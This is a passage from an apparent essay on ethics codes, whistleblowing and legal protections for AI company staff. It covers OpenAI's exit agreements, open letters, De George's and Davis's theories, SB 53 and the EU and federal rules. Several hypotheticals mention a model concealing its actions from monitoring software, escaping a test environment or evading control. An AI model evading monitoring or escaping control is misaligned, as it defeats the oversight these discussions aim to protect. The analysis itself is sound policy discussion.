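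Newer research suggests that many software staff see ethical problems but lack the power to fix them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students choose jobs, cites earlier work by Widder and colleagues, who found that the engineers they studied worried mostly about how others would use the technology and had little influence over that use. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), based on a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research showing that codes such as ACM's often lack guidance people can act on. A company can then use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything.

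### How ACM and AAAI enforce their codes

ACM and AAAI both rely on members to report violations. Under AAAI's code, a member who notices a breach "should consider reporting" it. AAAI's Executive Council, or a committee it appoints, may then review the report and can suspend or expel the person responsible. The code doesn't require AAAI to open a case or publish its decisions. It is meant for everyone who uses AI in an impactful way, but AAAI can discipline only its members.

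In principle, the code could apply to executives. It sets a higher standard for leaders and condemns anyone who designs or carries out processes that tend to enable violations. If an AAAI member who ran a company's safety department set up a system for hiding bad test results, a colleague could report her to the association.

AAAI could help practitioners by publishing ethics decisions, even if it never expelled anyone. Its guidelines contain no worked cases like those of NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, so a practitioner can't look up whether one odd result in 300 test runs counts as a sign of "system risks". AAAI could answer such questions without investigating real people, which would cost much less than a full disciplinary system.

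### Codes as support for refusing

Defenders of codes can reply that the ACM experiment tested the wrong thing. On Davis's view, a code gives an engineer confidence that her colleagues would also refuse unethical work, even if it changes no one's opinion of what is right. McNamara and colleagues mention that a code gives employees a reason to decline such work, but their experiment couldn't test this benefit.

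Even a small change in individual behavior could matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that a manager needs one signature to release a model and can ask five people, who decide independently. If each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a code raises each person's chance of refusing to 90 percent, the chance that all five refuse rises to about 59 percent. The ACM experiment would probably not have detected a change of ten percentage points, but in this example that change nearly doubles the chance of stopping the release.

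The same ten-point increase has very little effect when fewer people would refuse to begin with. If a code raises each person's chance of refusing from 50 to 60 percent, the chance that all five refuse rises from about 3 percent to 8 percent. Only about 56 percent of the professionals in the experiment chose not to write the Dieselgate software, which is close to this level. A code that most practitioners ignore would therefore be almost useless to the few who follow it.

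Real colleagues don't decide independently. One refusal can make the next easier, and a manager who expects everyone to refuse may not ask at all. But managers can choose whom to ask. At Thiokol, someone else signed after Allan McDonald refused. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the cheating software but didn't go to the authorities.

The reply is plausible, but a better experiment could test it. Researchers could have someone play a manager who pressures participants to approve an unsafe product, and pay participants less if they refuse. Some participants would only read a code, while others would also learn that all their colleagues had publicly agreed to follow it. If the second group refused more often, that would be some direct evidence for Davis's view.

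## The right to warn and the duty to warn

When an engineer refuses to approve a dangerous product, the public may still know nothing about it. To warn people outside the company, she usually has to reveal something her employer wants to keep private. Engineering codes can require such warnings, but staff at AI companies have had to argue that they should be allowed to give them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

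In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

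OpenAI's agreement put at risk money that departing staff had already earned, whereas companies often offer extra pay in return for a promise of silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, and expected to lose his equity as a result.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a statement that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they signed. He also said he had not known about the provision and should have. But Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, and Gizmodo reported that Altman had signed them. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely. Some employees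 had been given only a week to decide whether to sign. Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

A threat that OpenAI never carried out could still have kept people quiet, because departing employees couldn't know that the company was bluffing. It also made former employees' silence hard to interpret, since someone who didn't criticize OpenAI might have been content or might have signed an agreement she wasn't allowed to mention.

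### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have non-public information about the risks of their systems, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They said confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be causing the problem. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

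The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
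3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. If other processes have failed and a current or former employee then makes confidential information about risks public, the company will not punish that person for it.

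The fourth principle is the most controversial because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should release no more of it than necessary and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public. A company could therefore reduce leaks by building a good reporting channel. But the letter doesn't say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee will probably disagree about both.

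Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Five of them had left OpenAI and one had left Google DeepMind, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier developer to sign openly. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

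OpenAI could cite an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, although The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee. A hotline would satisfy the signatories' request only if callers could verify their anonymity and their concerns could also reach regulators and outside experts. Later in 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation against staff who report problems in good faith. Anthropic promised the same year not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These are real improvements, but the companies made these promises voluntarily and can withdraw them.

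A company that adopted all four principles could still end up in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and two colleagues. Korbak had been talking to METR, an evaluator of the kind the signatories had in mind when they referred to independent expert organisations. The principles would have allowed him to raise a concern about risk with METR if he protected trade secrets, but someone would still have to decide whether he had protected them.

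### Permission, protection and obligation

An employee has a moral permission to warn the public if doing so would not be wrong, though her employer might still fire her for it. She has a protected right to warn if her employer must not punish her for it, but she can choose not to use that right. She has a duty to warn if keeping quiet would be wrong.

NSPE's code requires engineers to warn of danger but can't protect those who do. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked for protection for people who warn, but it didn't require anyone to do so. A researcher who saw a danger and said nothing would not have violated it.

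People who have a duty to warn but no protection may have to sacrifice their careers to fulfil it, and many won't. If they have only a right to warn, warnings depend on individual courage. The Ethics Centre similarly criticises the philosopher Richard De George's well-known guidelines for whistleblowers for leaving out the moral courage needed to follow them. When few people use the right, a manager can also easily dismiss someone who does as difficult. That person has a better answer if their profession required them to speak.

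### De George's conditions

De George proposed his guidelines for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. It is permissible to go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable";
2. the employees have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

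Going public becomes obligatory if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the serious harm.

Suppose an AI company plans to let its newest model design and train a successor with little human supervision. A researcher who helped train the model finds that the company's monitoring software misses a fifth of the model's attempts to conceal what it is doing. She tells her manager, the head of safety and finally the board. They listen but decide to go ahead because a rival is close behind. The model hasn't harmed anyone, and no law forbids the plan.

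De George's conditions don't mention the law, so it doesn't matter whether the plan is legal. The researcher has also exhausted the company's internal channels. But De George requires that the company "will" do serious harm, and nobody knows that the plan will do any. If he meant that harm must be certain, the researcher may not go public, and Roger Boisjoly would not have been permitted to go public about the O-rings before the *Challenger* launch either. Requiring a realistic chance of serious harm is more sensible, and by that standard she may warn the public.

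She almost certainly has no obligation to go public. An impartial observer would believe her figures about the monitoring software, but might not agree that the company's policy was wrong, because qualified people disagree about what such a model would do if it escaped supervision. She also has little evidence that going public would prevent the harm. The company might carry on anyway, or the rival might take the same risk a month later.

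De George's obligation is therefore weakest for new dangers that experts disagree about, which are the ones many AI safety practitioners fear most. A decent reason for this is that going public can end someone's career, and it seems harsh to demand that sacrifice when it would probably achieve nothing. NSPE's duty to notify an authority applies sooner, because it holds even if the engineer doubts that the authority will act. But notifying an authority in confidence is a much smaller step than going to the press.

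### Davis's complicity theory

Michael Davis thinks that theories like De George's don't fit what real whistleblowers do. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tests his alternative on Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission on *Challenger*. Boisjoly testified too late to prevent the astronauts' deaths, yet he seems to have been right to testify. A defender of De George can reply that a false official record would have been harmful too, because NASA might have repeated its mistakes.

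Davis bases the duty to warn on complicity in wrongdoing, so an employee must reveal a serious moral wrong by her organisation if her own work would otherwise contribute to it. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that, on this view, complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. A researcher therefore doesn't have to show that anyone has been harmed or that going public would work.

She does have to show that the company is doing something wrong. She could argue that it is exposing millions of people to a grave danger without their knowledge or consent, and that this is wrong even if the harm never happens. The board could reply that every new technology carries some risk, that it considered her evidence honestly, and that a delay would only benefit a less careful rival. If the board is right, she merely disagrees with a difficult decision, and Davis's theory gives her no duty to reveal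 it.

The case becomes much easier if the company lies, for example by publishing a safety report that falsely claims its monitoring catches nearly everything. Deceiving the public about the evidence is wrong no matter who is right about the danger, and a researcher whose work supports the report is helping to do so. Davis's theory would then clearly require her to speak. De George's conditions would also be easier to meet, because she could prove that the report was false and publicity would at least correct it.

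Under Davis's theory, an engineer who resigns quietly might not have done enough, because the company would still be using the model she trained. His theory is therefore most demanding for the people who build AI systems, and much less demanding for an accountant who happens to see the monitoring results. That seems wrong if the accountant could prevent a disaster with one telephone call. Each theory is probably right about part of the duty. A person can have one reason to speak because she can prevent harm, and another because she helped to cause it.

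### Pacing the Frontier

Two years after the right-to-warn letter, a much larger group of AI company employees signed another, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for a pause.

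The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement's website soon listed 1,171, and Zvi reports 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded much more warmly than one would expect to a staff protest. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

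The 2026 letter does not show that AI staff had become freer to warn the public since 2024, when almost half of the signatories hid their names. The 2024 signatories wanted their employers to give up some power over them. Those who signed in 2026 wanted the government to prepare tools that their employers also said they wanted, and an employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has signed too.

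The wording also let people sign despite disagreeing about the danger and about whether to slow down. Zvi praises the letter for separating preparation from any decision to slow down, and for not spelling out the full extent of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of the signatories' differences. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

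John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This is useful because an employee who privately worries about the pace of AI research now knows that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors share at least some of her concern. Davis's agreement among practitioners depends on similar knowledge, but it also requires people to know what the others will do, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* didn't promise to do anything.

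### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Posts by Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

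Jacob Coxon's warning was mostly about where he thought the AI race was heading. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. He also said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press.

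Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed part of this. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes a reply in which he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also said that Anthropic was "trying its best". His reply is good evidence that some insiders are as frightened as Coxon claimed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, which Coxon also alleged.

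De George's obligation would not have applied to Coxon, because he had no particular product failure to document and no strong evidence that his posts would slow the race. Davis's theory fits him better. International Business Times reports that he first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore". If he was right that the race was seriously wrong, his three years of work had contributed to that wrong, and speaking publicly was a reasonable way to stop being complicit.

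Resigning makes a warning more credible, but the person who resigns loses access and influence inside the company. Coxon can no longer see what Anthropic is training or object at the next meeting. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, and those who left will be able to tell outsiders less about the company each year.

### Objections to protecting staff who warn

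The best objection to the right-to-warn principles is that some AI secrets are dangerous to reveal. A document that shows how a model evades monitoring could help someone make a model do the same. Details of a cyberattack that a model discovered could help criminals carry it out. Nobody can take back such information once it is public, and a frightened employee may be a poor judge of what is safe to release.

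The signatories responded by proposing to limit disclosures and send them first to people who can keep them confidential. A researcher can also usually reveal a conclusion without revealing the method. She could tell the public that the monitoring misses one attempt in five without explaining which attempts it misses. These measures answer much of the objection, but companies and staff can still disagree about which details are sensitive, as OpenAI and the three researchers it fired apparently did. An independent body that could examine the material in confidence would help both sides.

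Companies can also object that most employees have incomplete information. A researcher who finds a gap in the monitoring may not know that another team is already fixing it. That is a good reason to require her to ask inside the company first, as De George does, but not to prevent her from ever speaking publicly, because the company decides how much she can see and can publish the missing facts if she is wrong. The board also has incomplete information if managers have filtered what reaches it.

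Warnings may also damage trust among colleagues. After resigning, Coxon told WIRED that people at Anthropic described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Colleagues who expect their remarks to be published may stop discussing their fears frankly, and a safety team that can't talk frankly will miss things. But companies that punish criticism create the same problem, because staff who fear their managers also keep quiet. It would help to distinguish between revealing a test result that the public needs and repeating what a colleague said over lunch. The right-to-warn principles protect criticism of the company's risks, and a professional code could add a duty to leave colleagues' private remarks out of warnings where possible.

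Philosophers such as Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola avoid part of this conflict by treating whistleblowing as a way for a healthy organisation to correct itself. Jing objects that this view relies on organisations that are already transparent and working well. The view is a good model for a company's reporting policy, but an employee most needs outside protection when her company no longer wants to correct itself.

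### What a letter can do that a duty can't

A professional duty works best on a specific finding, such as a gap in the monitoring software. It is much less useful to someone who thinks each model is safe enough to release but the race between companies is reckless, because no single evaluator is responsible for the race and no safety report covers it. A public letter suits that problem better, since its signatories can ask governments to do what no employee or company can do alone. It can also attract people who would never agree on a common code, as *Pacing the Frontier* did, and it needs no tribunal.

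But people choose when to sign a letter, and they usually sign once. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not oblige anyone to report anything afterwards. A duty to warn would apply on the day a researcher found a problem, even if she was junior, unknown and due to receive her equity the next month. Her manager and colleagues would know in advance that she had to report it.

The signatories included people with influence over how their companies treat staff. They could have added a promise that their companies would never punish an employee for taking a concern about risk to a regulator or an independent evaluator. Fewer people would probably have signed, but the letter would have been more useful to employees with concerns to report.

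## What the law protects when AI staff report a danger

In most of the United States, what a company can do to a junior researcher who reports a danger in its model depends on whether the danger is illegal.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law leaves a gap

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Government employees have broader protection, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

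Most state laws also protect only reports of illegal conduct. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the section doesn't cover contractors, or employees who report a danger that is legal.

Many of the dangers that worry AI safety practitioners break no law, at least until someone gets hurt. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model could escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because failing to contain a test is not clearly a crime. The signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter had complained about the same gap in legal protection.

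Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger even when no one has broken a law, or by making risky conduct illegal so that existing protections cover reports of it. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

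The main whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 apply to a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights that causes harm. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. On a broad reading, the definition would also cover everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to the few people who deal with catastrophic risks.

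A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53. She may also report that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

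- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a model that might kill 40 people, and one that might kill hundreds in separate accidents. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directed the model to carry it out.

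SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires an employee to have only "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so it can protect her even if she is wrong. She can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't expressly protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, even in an emergency.

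Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter standard. If her suspicion is honest but poorly founded and the company identifies her, the law may not protect her. SB 53 doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify her, and a safety team may be small enough for managers to guess who made the report, as BART's managers did.

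If the company punishes her, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a judge finds that the report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired her anyway. The company would win on that point under the usual civil standard, but would probably lose under SB 53 because 60 percent is not clear and convincing.

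A court can also grant temporary relief before trial, but it must first consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker. LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

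SB 53's transparency rules may be its most useful part for employees. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. Since these rules are law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency, whether or not she works on safety. She can also check the company's conduct against a published document, which is much easier than estimating how many people a model might kill.

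### The late amendments to SB 53

The San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 could have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protections to employees in critical safety roles. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

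The narrower definition disappointed some early supporters. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, said it threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk would cause enough damage. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the law requires reasonable cause, which is less than proof, but this may not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk her job.

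Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Companies worried that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and he thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. His group wanted to protect the public while respecting the companies' concern.

Gandhi's worry is reasonable, but restricting who can report is a poor way to protect trade secrets. A contractor who tests a model may know the same things as a safety employee. SB 53 has other safeguards for secrets. It protects only reports made to government or inside the company, exempts them from public-records requests, and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

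State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the law "a very bold new step" because it covers unsafe practices that may be legal. But the San Francisco Public Press reports that laws for the aviation, car and railway industries already covered such practices, and that they covered contractors too.

The newspaper also claims that SB 53 usually protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but the enacted text doesn't support this. Past harm is part of the definition of most critical safety incidents, and that definition determines who counts as a covered employee. But the dangers covered employees may report include those that haven't hurt anyone yet.

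### The European Union's protections

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to reports that someone has broken the Act. Each member state has its own version of the Directive's rules, so the details vary by country.

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's subcontractors. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which matters because, as LawAI notes, both spouses often work in AI.

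The Directive protects a person only if she has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report a violation that is very likely to happen as well as one that already has. She can use her employer's internal channel or go directly to a public authority. The Directive also protects her if she goes public, provided the authority has failed to act in time or she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had a justified reason for the action that harmed her.

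The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. It lets people stay anonymous while reporting suspected violations and answering follow-up questions.

Article 87 protects reports of violations, so it might not cover a report of a danger when no rule has been broken. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger is therefore probably breaking the law, and an employee who reports it would be reporting a violation.

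### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The bill would protect a person who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. The person would need only a reasonable belief that the report is true, and could make it to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

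Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. They object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to address both whether the danger existed and whether the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The problem may be smaller than they fear, because the bill protects an employee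 who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. But deleting the words would be simpler than waiting years for courts to interpret them.

They also note that the bill doesn't cover the staff of independent evaluators. A researcher at an organisation like METR may see that a developer has published only its favourable results, but she isn't the developer's employee or contractor. A similar gap undermined the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, too late to help most of those employees.

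Doubling an employee's lost pay may not compensate her if most of her wealth is in company stock, and courts have not settled how to treat unvested stock. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September but failed (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)). The bill was still pending on 5 November. Any single senator can block a bill under unanimous consent (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*), so the failed attempt is weak evidence of how a normal vote would go. Earlier in September, Rand Paul's objection alone had stopped another AI bill, which would have required an emergency "kill switch" (Anews'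 *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't become law by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

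Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship. But the bill has sponsors in both parties, and a Democrat could easily reintroduce it.

### The New York portal

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it confidentially through her office's online portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could use against a company, including rules on data security and computer hacking and, from 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act. The Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly.

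Employees can report through the portal, but their protection from retaliation comes from New York's existing labour law. That law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the danger is legal. Workers must usually make a good-faith attempt to tell their employer before going to a public body. New York already protects much of what the federal bill would, but mainly for people working in the state.

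### A skipped test

Suppose a large AI developer in California has promised in its published framework to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It skips the test to meet a launch date, then states publicly that it followed the framework. A safety employee and an independent contractor discover this. Neither knows whether the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the test. The table shows whether each law would protect them if they told the relevant government authority.

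| Law | Safety employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California law before SB 53 | Probably not | No |
| California law with SB 53 | Yes | Probably not |
| EU law, if they worked in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| New York law, if they worked in New York | Possibly | Possibly |
| Federal bill, if it passed | Possibly | Possibly |

Before SB 53, the company could probably have skipped the test legally. Now it has committed two violations, by breaking its own framework and by making a false statement about it. The safety employee can report both to the Attorney General without showing that the model could kill anyone. The contractor has the same evidence, but would have to persuade a court that she was really an employee.

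If the framework hadn't promised the test, the employee's position would be much weaker. She would have to argue that releasing the model created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, when she knows only that the company didn't run the test.

Skipping the test could violate the EU AI Act's requirement to evaluate the most capable models. Both people could report this from California through the AI Office's channel, but European employment law would do little to stop an American company from firing them there.

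The federal bill would cover the contractor but might not cover what she found, because SB 53 is a state law and the bill protects only reports of federal violations, security lapses and failures to respond to a danger. She would have to argue that releasing an untested model was such a failure. In New York, both people would face a similar difficulty unless they reasonably believed the company had also broken a law that the state's labour law recognises.

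An ideal law would combine SB 53's requirement that companies keep their safety promises with the federal bill's coverage of contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose much the same thing when they recommend that the federal bill protect reports of violations of state AI laws.

### A disputed dismissal

Even when the law clearly covers an employee, she has to prove that her employer punished her for the report. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies the allegation.

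The timing is weak evidence for her account. A genuine discrimination complaint could arrive at any time, and a company can't ignore one just because the person accused has recently criticised a product. OpenAI presumably has records that would help settle the question, such as its managers' messages and any complaint, but an employee usually has to sue to see them, and most people can't afford to sue a large company on a suspicion.

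The requirement that the company provide clear and convincing evidence would help her only if the law protected her objections. A product's danger to children would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have had to rely on section 1102.5 and show that she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break a law.

Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts should presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. This would help employees who can't see the company's records. It would also let someone who expected to be fired for misconduct gain the presumption by making a report first. But the employer could still present its evidence of misconduct, so the proposal seems fair overall.

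### Does protection lead people to report?

None of these laws requires an individual employee to report anything. Evidence from other fields suggests that protection encourages people to report, but that duties and rewards also influence whether they do.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1983 and 1992. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, the share who reported it rose from about 30 percent to about half. Congress had strengthened their protections in 1989, but a presidential order that year had also told federal employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption, so the surveys can't separate the effect of protection from the effect of a duty to report. Among those who reported, the share who said they had suffered retaliation or threats also rose, from about a quarter to more than a third.

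Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 and the federal bill don't offer rewards.

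Aviation shows that voluntary reporting can work well. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent well over a million confidential reports to a system that NASA runs. A pilot who promptly reports her own accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, so reporting makes her better off. An AI researcher who uses SB 53 successfully, however, may only keep her job or get it back.

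From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. A low number of reports could mean either that companies are behaving well or that their employees are afraid to report.

A professional duty to report dangers would make a report easier to defend to a manager, but the duty is fair only to people who are also protected when they report. In California, safety employees now have enough protection that a duty to report violations of SB 53 would be reasonable, but contractors should get the same protection before anyone requires them to report.

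## Reporting duties of lawyers and auditors as a model for AI companies

Whistleblower laws protect people who choose to report a danger, but lawyers and auditors who work for American listed companies are often required to report. When they find certain kinds of wrongdoing, they must take it to higher and higher levels of the company until someone deals with it, which is called up-the-ladder reporting. If nobody does, an auditor must make sure that a regulator finds out.

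AI companies could set up a similar process for escalating safety problems. They would have to adapt the rules for lawyers and auditors, because those rules mostly protect companies and investors from financial harm.

### The lawyer's duty to her client

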